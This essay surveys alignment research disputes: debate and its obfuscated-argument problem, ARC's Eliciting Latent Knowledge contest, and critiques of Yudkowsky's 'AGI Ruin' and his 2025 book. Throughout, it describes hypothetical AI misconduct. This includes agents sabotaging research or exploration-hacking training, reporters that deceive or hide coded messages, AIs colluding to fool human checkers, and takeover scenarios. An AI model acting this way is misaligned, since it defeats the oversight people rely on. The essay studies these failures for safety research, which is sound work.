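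They concluded that debate could be trusted only when the argument is small enough to check or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may know the answer from long experience, but an argument that a layperson could follow step by step may be enormous. IDA has the same difficulty because it also has to build trust in a large argument from many small, understandable pieces. They therefore called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" of both methods. It comes close to the kind of obstruction Greenblatt's commenter wanted. It is clear, it affects more than one proposal, and one of the people who found it invented IDA and helped invent debate.

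### Three repairs

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first major repair, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that a human could judge. The other rechecks all the steps and points to a false one, and the human examines only that step. If the argument has 100 steps, the AI checks all 100 and the human checks one. The repair adds the assumption that the AI can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often fails because a computation may be short in the form the AI uses but far too long to write out in a form a human can judge. The repair therefore does not cover the large arguments for which people most wanted debate.

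The same three researchers tried to recover some of these in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. A prover that doesn't know which parts are false can't reliably tell which estimates are wrong, so it has no advantage in making an argument with an error that neither side can find. The protocol assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change with small errors in the parts.

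Researchers disagreed about how much this changed. One commenter admired the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much alter anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The same commenter found the paper's title, which referred to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Another asked why, and suggested that the remaining problem was completeness, meaning that an honest debater might be unable to prove a true claim even though a dishonest one could no longer win by obfuscation.

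*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, makes this trade explicit. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can then pick a part and continue the debate there, or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

In one example, Alice says that most of the published papers on a question support her claim. Suppose there are 99 papers and she is wrong, so at most 49 support her. If she says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says that 50 do, she may be wrong about only one.

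| Alice's argument | Fewest false parts if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds a false part |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps are true | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 of 66 | about 26% |

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, defined so that Bob can always choose a false part with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice claims the support of two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. If she needs all 100 steps to be true, ρ is 100. In a debate with d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false final claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. An exhaustive check would cover 99³ final claims, or about 970,000. With ρ = 100 and three levels, his guaranteed chance is one in a million, and the argument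 has a million final claims, so the debate saves no checking.

The new protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The 2026 proof covers each question individually, whereas the 2025 proof allowed the debaters to be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. In the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator had a winning response to any dishonest strategy, but that response could depend on the strategy in complicated ways, which makes training harder.

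Li and colleagues also prove a limit on further repairs of this kind. If a protocol's only information about human judgement comes from answers to questions, the number of questions required grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about the structure of human judgement.

Dropping the second debater doesn't remove the need for such conditions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has a single AI prove its answer to a verifier. Li and colleagues discuss a method of this type that works if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is again a form of robustness, while the second would be a strong assumption to make about the structure of people's judgements.

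The 2020 objection that a dishonest debater could win, or at least leave the judge unable to decide, has therefore narrowed. The remaining concern is that an honest debater may lose when the only arguments for a true claim are fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew a similar boundary when they said that only small or robust arguments could be trusted, but researchers now have a precise definition of robustness and a proof that black-box methods can't get past that boundary.

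They still disagree about how much the restriction excludes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on arguments it excludes. Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on vague human judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong. Both can be right, because a judge may have good reason to reject a fragile argument and still have no way to supervise an AI whose decision depends on it.

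Whether the objection is fatal depends on what debate is meant to achieve. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything a model knows. The objection remains decisive against that goal unless somebody finds stable arguments for everything or justifies stronger assumptions about human judgement. But it only limits the scope of debate if the goal is to help people supervise AI on questions with robust evidence. There is some experimental support for this more modest use, as Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate helped weaker language models judge other models' answers more accurately.

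### What a safety case would still need

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate to make it honest and continue training it while it works. The case has four main claims:

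- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

All four are necessary. The repairs to debate mainly address the second, and even there they leave two premises unsettled: that the questions that matter have stable arguments, and that the human judge is right about the final, simple claims. In the proofs, the judge's answers are the standard of truth, so if people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the protocol will reward the debater who agrees with them.

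The fourth claim determines how much honesty is enough. A company can survive a few false results if other researchers repeat the important experiments, but "mostly honest" is not enough if a single false report could lead it to release a dangerous system. The stronger guarantee from 2026 helps, but it applies to debaters that follow the best strategy, and training may produce debaters that only approximate that strategy.

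The first claim faces an objection that none of the three repairs addresses. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain kinds of answer during training, so that developers never get the chance to reward them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The model could then remain worse at debate than training was supposed to make it, and a proof about skilled debaters wouldn't apply to it. In response, the sketch assumes that developers can guarantee enough exploration, but nobody yet knows how to do this for very capable models. In Greenblatt's discussion, some people expect researchers to solve the problem, while others take it as a reason to use debate only up to an intermediate level of capability.

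## Eliciting latent knowledge: a contest in which one counterexample defeats a proposal

People who disagreed about debate often disagreed about what it had to achieve. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a problem with the standard for success set in advance. A solution has to work in every plausible case, so a critic can defeat a proposal by describing one plausible case in which it fails.

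In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that people can't check. They call this problem ELK. They had concluded that neither debate nor amplification would be enough to solve it, even if researchers overcame every other objection to those methods.

### The diamond and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses a camera recording and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos look good to them.

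A video may look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about situations that people fully understand, reward correct answers, and hope it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would answer the training questions correctly. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

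| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| It is, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera undetectably | No | Yes |

The training examples all resemble the first two rows, where the answers are identical. If the labellers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

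### What counts as a counterexample

Christiano had described his way of working earlier that year, in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He alternates between thinking of a training method and telling a plausible story about how it fails. He rejects the method if he can tell a single story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, or in which the method makes AI too expensive to compete with AI built without it. A story is plausible if it contradicts nothing he knows about the world, even if it is unlikely.

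Christiano and colleagues turn this into a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then tells a story about how the predictor might work and which bad reporter the training could produce. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the story is inconsistent. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

To win at ELK, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Suppose the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief will leave a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. This example meets all three conditions. Cases in which people could dispute whether the answer was wrong don't count.

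Failure stories can be wrong too. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms, and people can't connect the simulation to anything they care about. He noticed that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. He repaired the objection by giving the AI a simpler, though still alien, model of the world, which brought back the original difficulty.

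Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to invent another. They also limit how much extra computation a proposal can require, because if the safe version of an AI needs much more than the unsafe one, somebody may build the unsafe one.

### From one repair to the next

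The builder first tries to repair the obvious training method with better data. A trusted person operates the building, tries to fool the observers, and then writes down the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of and checks only 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, so the direct translator does better.

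The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter passes training because the operator's tricks all use ideas people can have. It fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human understands.

The next repair is to teach people such facts with the help of AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the protein's shape. Within a competitive computing budget, people might therefore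 never learn enough to recognise the tampering.

This counterexample matters less for a developer who can supply the extra computation. One reader similarly suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people share. Someone conceded in reply that this might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of system. But ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

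The builder can also search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker answers that the best picture may contain no concept of a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't tell from it whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues then tried penalising reporters for the amount of computation they use, which might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the situation, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. If the predictor is large enough, however, looking things up could take longer than simulating the person. Although any counterexample defeats a proposal, they still thought this one "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because somebody might find training questions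 that are hard enough for the human simulator.

### The prize contest

ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample already published. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC also gave four people retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 for earlier proposals.

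ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that in the first round ARC judged 30 of the proposals submitted before January 14th, from 25 people, and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody received the $50,000 ARC had offered for a proposal it hadn't considered that was especially promising or took a new idea to break. Most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had already thought of.

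ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families and published counterexamples to them. These are some of the main ones:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random number and invents answers that fit the video |
| Reject reporters that would help someone predict human behaviour | The reporter scrambles its model of people so that nobody can reuse it |
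| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides a coded message in its answers |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | The predictor's internal state may change only slightly when the world changes a lot |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | Working out what people will believe may take less information than working out what is true |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor may adopt a new way of modelling the world, and simulating a person may be the easiest way to cover it |

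The proposal to require similar answers came from Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a false picture of the room, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator reports a theft every time, while a human simulator reports the first nine and then says the diamond is safe, so a penalty on sudden changes should count against the simulator. But a predictor might describe the world in sentences, and adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change suddenly too.

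The prizes depended on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat a proposal. A reporter that is rewarded for helping another AI can hide information in its choice of words. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so proposals that failed this way received only an honourable mention. Better versions removed the choice of words and checked that the answers were consistent with one another. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in facts nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a further pessimistic assumption, so it awarded those versions prizes.

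A defeated proposal could still be valuable, because it took a stranger world to make it fail than to make earlier proposals fail. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls", slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes it had no time to correct.

### Could any sensor reveal the theft?

One entrant, who had just won an award, disputed a counterexample. The proposal was to train a model to predict what any sensor would show, given its description. People could then look at predicted readings from many sensors that nobody had built, some of which might reveal the tampering.

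ARC worried that the model would learn only from sensors that existed. If someone described one that didn't, the model might conclude that something odd had happened to its data, and its predictions could be useless. ARC also thought that some tampering might escape every sensor. An AI could secretly build tiny machines that replaced the objects in the room with fakes and imitated the result of almost any experiment, including the sound and yolk of a breaking egg. Or the AI could find each sensor and tamper with it, in which case the false reading might be the correct prediction.

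The entrant answered the first worry by having another AI write instructions for building each sensor, and noted that people could test the designs separately. The entrant couldn't think of a case in which the tiny machines would all become active before any sensor detected them, and asked for a specific example of harm that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect.

This dispute is partly about the burden of proof. ARC places it on the builder, who has to show that a failure is impossible, so being unable to imagine one isn't enough. But the rules also let the builder ask for details, and the entrant's request for them was fair.

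In reply to the entrant's original proposal, ARC had pointed out that even if a sensor revealed tiny machines in somebody's brain, people might not understand why that was bad. The entrant wanted an AI to choose the most alarming readings and explain them in under five pages. ARC answered that this AI might learn to consider only the sensors used in its training, and a thief could fool those. The entrant's arguments weaken the story about an undetectable army, but they don't show that people would always understand what the sensors detected.

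Another dispute was about whether the AI had any knowledge to elicit. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the problem, a builder proposed measuring how far each of the AI's possible states of the world lies from anything in the human model, and treating distant ones with suspicion. The breaker described an AI that connects the camera to a box simulating exactly what people expect to see, which makes the distance zero. The builder objected that the AI's model would then no longer contain any knowledge of the difference, leaving nothing to elicit. The breaker replied that the AI knew about the tampering because it had planned it.

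### Judging by the worst case

Christiano and colleagues say this method lets them test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who also thought of predicting hypothetical sensors, spent about five hours learning the problem and one hour coming up with both the proposal and a counterexample. The method also avoids some arguments about definitions, because ARC can recognise a clear failure even though it has no precise definition of knowledge or ambiguity.

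Shah nevertheless didn't think he could apply the method as Christiano did. Designers can never foresee every situation, so a critic can defeat any proposal with a story in which the AI learned a rule that works in the situations the designers considered and fails in one they missed. Christiano answered that a critic has to keep adding detail, such as what the AI learned and why that leads it to kill people. He accepts a story after a limited number of these steps, treating it as "plausible until proven implausible", and he agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion.

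Deciding when a counterexample defeats a proposal involves a lot of discretion, and even Christiano didn't always stop work on a proposal as soon as there was a plausible story about how it could fail. Shah recalled that people had raised hard cases for amplification early on, such as translating between two languages with helpers who each know only one, and asked why Christiano had taken so long to look for a different algorithm. Christiano said there had probably always been some story about how amplification could fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions.

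Other critics objected to the kind of failure story the method allows. One commenter, who had designed safeguards that make an AI easier to oversee, pointed out that a critic can always construct a very unlikely failure. He asked whether he could assume that the risk of such a failure was low. Christiano does sometimes add assumptions about the world, but only after his existing ideas have failed and he has looked for contradictions in the failure stories.

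An outsider complained in *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* that ARC seemed to forbid assumptions about how the AI works, yet built its examples on Bayes nets, diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. Christiano and colleagues agree that no real AI would reason so neatly, but argue that a strategy must still work if the AI does, however unlikely that is. Christiano also doubts that a method that fails for simple reasoning would succeed for complicated reasoning, and says he hasn't seen a method that relies on complexity to work.

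That is a good reason to study simple cases, but it doesn't show that the counterexamples are likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the obvious training method would produce an honest reporter, and they would use many of the defeated ideas in a practical attempt. The human simulator is decisive against the claim that this training always works, but it only weakens the claim that it would probably work for a particular model. Nobody can tell how much it weakens that claim without evidence about what real networks learn.

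### After the contest

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. A later reviewer of the announcement still considered the problem open. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) formalized the problem mathematically, using diagrams that show how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

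ARC now works mostly on a different problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan to analyse a model's internal structure and estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple neural networks, typically with less computation than averaging their outputs over random inputs.

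This plan accepts some risk, so a single imaginable failure no longer rules out a model. A worst case can still defeat the method of estimation, and the one that worries ARC resembles a counterexample from the contest. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each new structure as it forms.

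The part of the plan closest to ELK would detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when a thief hacks a camera to show a diamond. The researcher says nobody has managed to state this idea as a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside for now. A reader had earlier called one of ARC's approaches to ELK unfalsifiable. Its author replied that the approach had three steps, and that the third was hard to judge before the outcome of the first was known. Until ARC fills in those steps, a breaker has few specific claims to test with counterexamples.

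## "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and its critics

ARC's contest tested proposals one at a time, and a single plausible failure was enough to defeat a proposal. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", 43 numbered points about why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason roughly as well as people in nearly every field, to kill everyone. His standard of success was much lower than ARC's. He would accept any method of getting a powerful AGI to perform one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought nobody was on course to meet even that standard.

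A lower standard for a proposal requires its critic to prove more, so Yudkowsky had to show that every available method would almost certainly fail. He thought researchers could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expected them to have neither.

### What the list contains

Yudkowsky tried several times to write an organised case, but readers had different reasons for hope and each wanted theirs answered first, so he settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Items 1 to 9 argue that the problem is deadly and that people can't avoid it by building only weak AI. Items 10 to 36 cover technical difficulties and schemes he considers unworkable. Items 37 to 43 criticise the field of AI safety.

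Yudkowsky describes only two items as enough on their own to defeat a proposal, and each applies only to certain proposals. Neither shows by itself that AGI will kill everyone. In item 10, he argues that developers have to train an AGI in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, since they can't wait for it to kill people and then correct it. He thinks this defeats many proposals whose supporters never worked out what training they would do. In item 16, he argues that training an AI towards a goal doesn't make it want that goal. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Item 16 defeats proposals that assume an AI will adopt whatever goal developers train it on.

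Item 3 applies to every proposal. An AGI must already be safe the first time it is capable of killing everyone, because nobody will be left to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and says that practically all of the danger comes from it, so by his own account his argument depends on this premise.

Item 35 objects to methods in which AIs check each other's work. In its example, an AGI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs from another that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both do better by deceiving the humans.

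Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered that early AIs will be too messy to reason about each other's code like this. He added that developers needn't rely on what the AIs want, since they can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Christiano called Yudkowsky's position "a conjunction that fails if either step fails", because it requires both that the AIs will cooperate and that this kind of training can't produce useful checks. Even if item 35 is right, it affects only plans in which AIs check one another. Yudkowsky also limits the argument about code to AIs above human level.

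Item 13 mainly supports other items. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in very capable AI, so work on weaker systems won't reveal them. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If deception appears about midway through these problems, half of them will first appear after it does. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the order of the problems hardly changes the odds of survival, because researchers who fail to solve deception will die anyway, and if they solve it, they can study the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, added in *On AGI Ruin* that even cats and dogs deceive people, so the problem should be easy to produce in a weak, safe system.

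If item 13 is wrong, developers still get only one critical try, but they are better prepared for it. Christiano agreed that there would be only one critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people could learn nothing useful from earlier failures, which Christiano denied.

### Alternatives or links in a chain

How much refuting one item weakens the argument depends on how the items combine. Suppose there are five independent items, each with a 50% chance of being right. If any one of them is enough to establish the conclusion, refuting one only lowers the chance that at least one is right from about 97% to 94%. If the conclusion needs all five, refuting one breaks the argument.

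| How the objections combine | Chance that they establish the conclusion | After a critic refutes one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | about 97% | about 94% |
| All five are needed | about 3% | 0% |

Mowshowitz liked the list but wished Yudkowsky had mapped which items depended on which. He rebuilt it as a chain of nine claims leading to a tenth, doom. The nine include claims that an unsafe AGI kills everyone quickly, that only a powerful AGI could stop other people from building dangerous ones, that rivals catch up with the leading developer within about two years, and that most known safety ideas don't work. Mowshowitz agreed that the conclusion follows from the nine claims, but he most doubted the claim about rivals, because the leading group might have an insight or a level of skill that others couldn't quickly copy.

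Christiano rejected a different part of the argument, the claim that safety required one dramatic act to stop everyone else. He argued that trustworthy AI systems might reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

Neither objection made its author feel safe. Mowshowitz thought the probability of doom would be unacceptably high even if all his doubts were justified. The premises can hold to different degrees, so weakening one makes doom less likely without ruling it out. His doubt about rivals is therefore a serious objection to the claim that doom is nearly certain, but a weak objection to the claim that the risk is too high.

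When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument's premises and conclusion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote out a chain of five premises, though he said people's actual reasons were many separate lines of evidence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports a single step with several advantages an AGI could have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and says that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform people quickly. Disproving one advantage therefore does not refute that step.

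Nate Soares of MIRI argued that people will survive only if many things go right, so any one failure could be fatal. He conceded that the failures are correlated, because a society that handles one problem well will probably handle others well. Listing more problems therefore could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

Hopes can also be alternatives, as Christiano pointed out, so developers don't need every safety method to work. The technical items on the list support one step in Yudkowsky's argument, which is that no available method will work. He needs at least one good objection to each method to establish this, while a critic can refute it with a single method that survives every objection that applies to it. The critic can therefore ignore any item that doesn't affect the method she is defending, but answering thirty items achieves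 little if the thirty-first defeats every method.

Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics have proved their case. Christiano, one of the critics, agreed that no current plan was especially likely to work without a lot of trial and revision. But Yudkowsky would have to show that the plans will still fail after that revision.

### Three ways a list can mislead

A "Gish gallop", named after the creationist Duane Gish, is the debating tactic of making so many points that an opponent can't answer them all. The audience may then take the unanswered points as conceded. "AGI Ruin" carries this risk because it lists 43 items, and so do the replies to it. Christiano replied with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". When a critic wrote a long response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky called it "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point, which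 readers could fairly ask of his own list.

A written list gives critics time to respond. *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* answers the list item by item, but its answers to items 3, 11, 17, 18 and 19 all rely on synthetic data, which developers can control because they generate it. Developers could use it to shape an AI's values, or to train the AI in a simulated world with fake opportunities to seize power and see whether it takes them. If synthetic data gives them less control than this, all five answers become weaker.

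Another failure is to hold only one side to a strict standard, which Scott Alexander calls an isolated demand for rigor. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of this, though not in those words. A research programme succeeds if future researchers find some way to make it work, so showing that one version fails doesn't show that the programme will. Yudkowsky objected, for example, that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to hide those thoughts. This is a good reason not to use the detector in training, but researchers might find other uses for it. Yudkowsky was much more willing to assume that a future AI would find some way to cause trouble than that researchers would find some way to make their programme work.

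The burden of proof may belong with the developer, as in a safety case, because a mistake with AGI may be impossible to reverse. But Yudkowsky also had a burden of proof, because he claimed that failure was nearly certain. He makes a similar complaint about his opponents in item 43, where he says that people answer warnings with "How can you be sure that will happen" when they should offer a plan or a reason why it won't.

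Critics can also pick the weakest item and treat it as the whole case. In item 2, Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which then build microscopic machines that kill everyone. Mowshowitz told readers who disliked this example to ignore it, because the argument requires only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win. An objection to the biology is therefore a nitpick unless it also counts against the other ways such a system could win.

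Christiano thought Yudkowsky had chosen weak targets himself. He said the list didn't address the most serious hopes for alignment, and he suspected that item 35 was a reply to "random things people say on the internet". Weak items may also make the strong ones less persuasive, an effect psychologists have tested for.

### The same few reasons

Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the list's length matters less than how often the same problems recur in it. Nearly all of items 10 to 15 concern behaviour that developers instil under safe conditions but that may not last under dangerous ones. Items 16 to 19 concern the gap between what training rewards and what an AI ends up wanting. Mowshowitz saw "a very consistent model of the situation" behind the separate points. If many plans fail for the same few reasons, a researcher who knows those reasons can reject a bad plan early. Those reasons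 would be the widely accepted obstructions that a commenter in Greenblatt's discussion said the field lacked.

ARC's work gives this defence some support. In item 19, Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to judge from a webcam's picture whether the world outside it is safe, which is ARC's problem of the diamond and the camera. In item 20, he says an AI that learns from human ratings will learn the raters' mistakes, as ARC's human simulator does. Christiano counted at least ten difficulties in ARC's report of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half of ARC's were also on his. So researchers who disagree about how likely disaster is have identified several of the same obstacles. But they had been arguing with each other for years, so they didn't reach this agreement entirely independently.

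Items on the list share reasons, so one good answer could remove several of them, and this also makes the list more fragile than 43 separate points would be. Christiano offered such an answer to the items about dangerous conditions. He expects developers to keep training AI as it gradually improves, so it would never have to make one large jump from safe to dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky instead expects sudden gains that break many safeguards at once.

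### The 2025 book

They were still disputing this when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that matters is whether the book is right that everyone would die. By that test, the complaint in Transformer's *Book Review* that the book is "such a chore to read" is a nitpick. The same review says the book should be a wake-up call.

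Other reviewers treated the book's argument as a chain of claims that must all hold. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called it "a daisy chain of thought experiments", and Kraus (2025) identified three weak links in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the same reasoning to the book's fictional account of an AI takeover. He objected that the story requires a series of unlikely events, such as an AI making biological weapons and blackmailing people without the authorities noticing, and that the chance of them all happening is tiny. A defender of the book replied that the AI tries many routes and has backups when one fails. Marcus's estimate may be right for that story, but the book's claim covers every route to the same outcome.

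The longest argument was about the speed of AI progress. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier complained that the book hardly defends fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. In an earlier version of the review, she wrote about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and called this premise "load-bearing for everything that follows".

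Vaniver (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a discussion of the review, pointed out that the AI in the book's scenario considers improving itself explosively and decides against it. The authors' online supplement says that their argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), tested the premise by going through a numbered summary of the book and asking which points needed it. He found that at least the first four didn't:

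- Superintelligence is possible.
- AI minds are alien, and nobody knows how to give them reliable values.
- Developers can't simply train AIs to be nice.
- Nearly any AI will want power.

The remaining point, the fifth, was that people get only one chance. Collier argued that if progress is continuous, they will get several. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft helps, but they still get only one attempt. Harms is right that practice on weaker AI doesn't provide a second critical try, but it may make the first more likely to succeed, as Christiano had argued in 2022.

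Collier narrowed her objection in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She admitted that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate, but she still thought the book's argument depended on a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. Without one, lessons from the earlier systems might help. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. But the book claims that everyone *will* die, and she thought gradual progress gave people a real chance of surviving. Her objection is strong against the book's title but weak against the milder claim, which she accepts.

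Some of Collier's evidence was wrong. She wrote that the AI in the scenario develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in numbers instead of words, and took this as a sign of a sharp break. A commenter replied that the AI's engineers had built this in. Another commenter agreed, but noted that the AI later develops a new way of thinking that its overseers' tools can't interpret, so Collier could correct the mistake and make the same objection. This commenter also answered the corrected objection, arguing that a small update could scramble the AI's reasoning enough to stop the tools from working without making the AI more capable, so the story doesn't need a sudden jump in ability.

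Harms put his lesser complaints under the heading "Nitpicks". One was about the book's proposal to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier had written that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies would "tank the global economy". Harms replied that eight of these chips cost over $200,000 and that few people own so many. The policy's cost doesn't affect whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so it is a nitpick as an objection to that claim, though it could be decisive for a government considering the ban.

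## Experiments on adding weak arguments to strong ones

The worry that the weak items in "AGI Ruin" undermine the strong ones resembles the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information can make people rely less on relevant information. Psychologists have studied this effect since 1981, when Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated and named it. In their experiments, people predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They drew strong conclusions from the hours alone, but predicted grades closer to the average when they also learned useless facts, such as how many plants the student kept.

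Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated this experiment with 160 undergraduates. Those who knew only the hours predicted grades about 0.58 points away from the college average of 3.0. When they also read that the student was cheerful or sometimes played tennis, the gap shrank to about 0.32. It shrank more, from 0.62 to 0.11, among students who expected to explain their answers in an interview, apparently because they tried to find a use for every detail. One, for example, decided that cheerfulness suggested the student was superficial and so would get poor grades.

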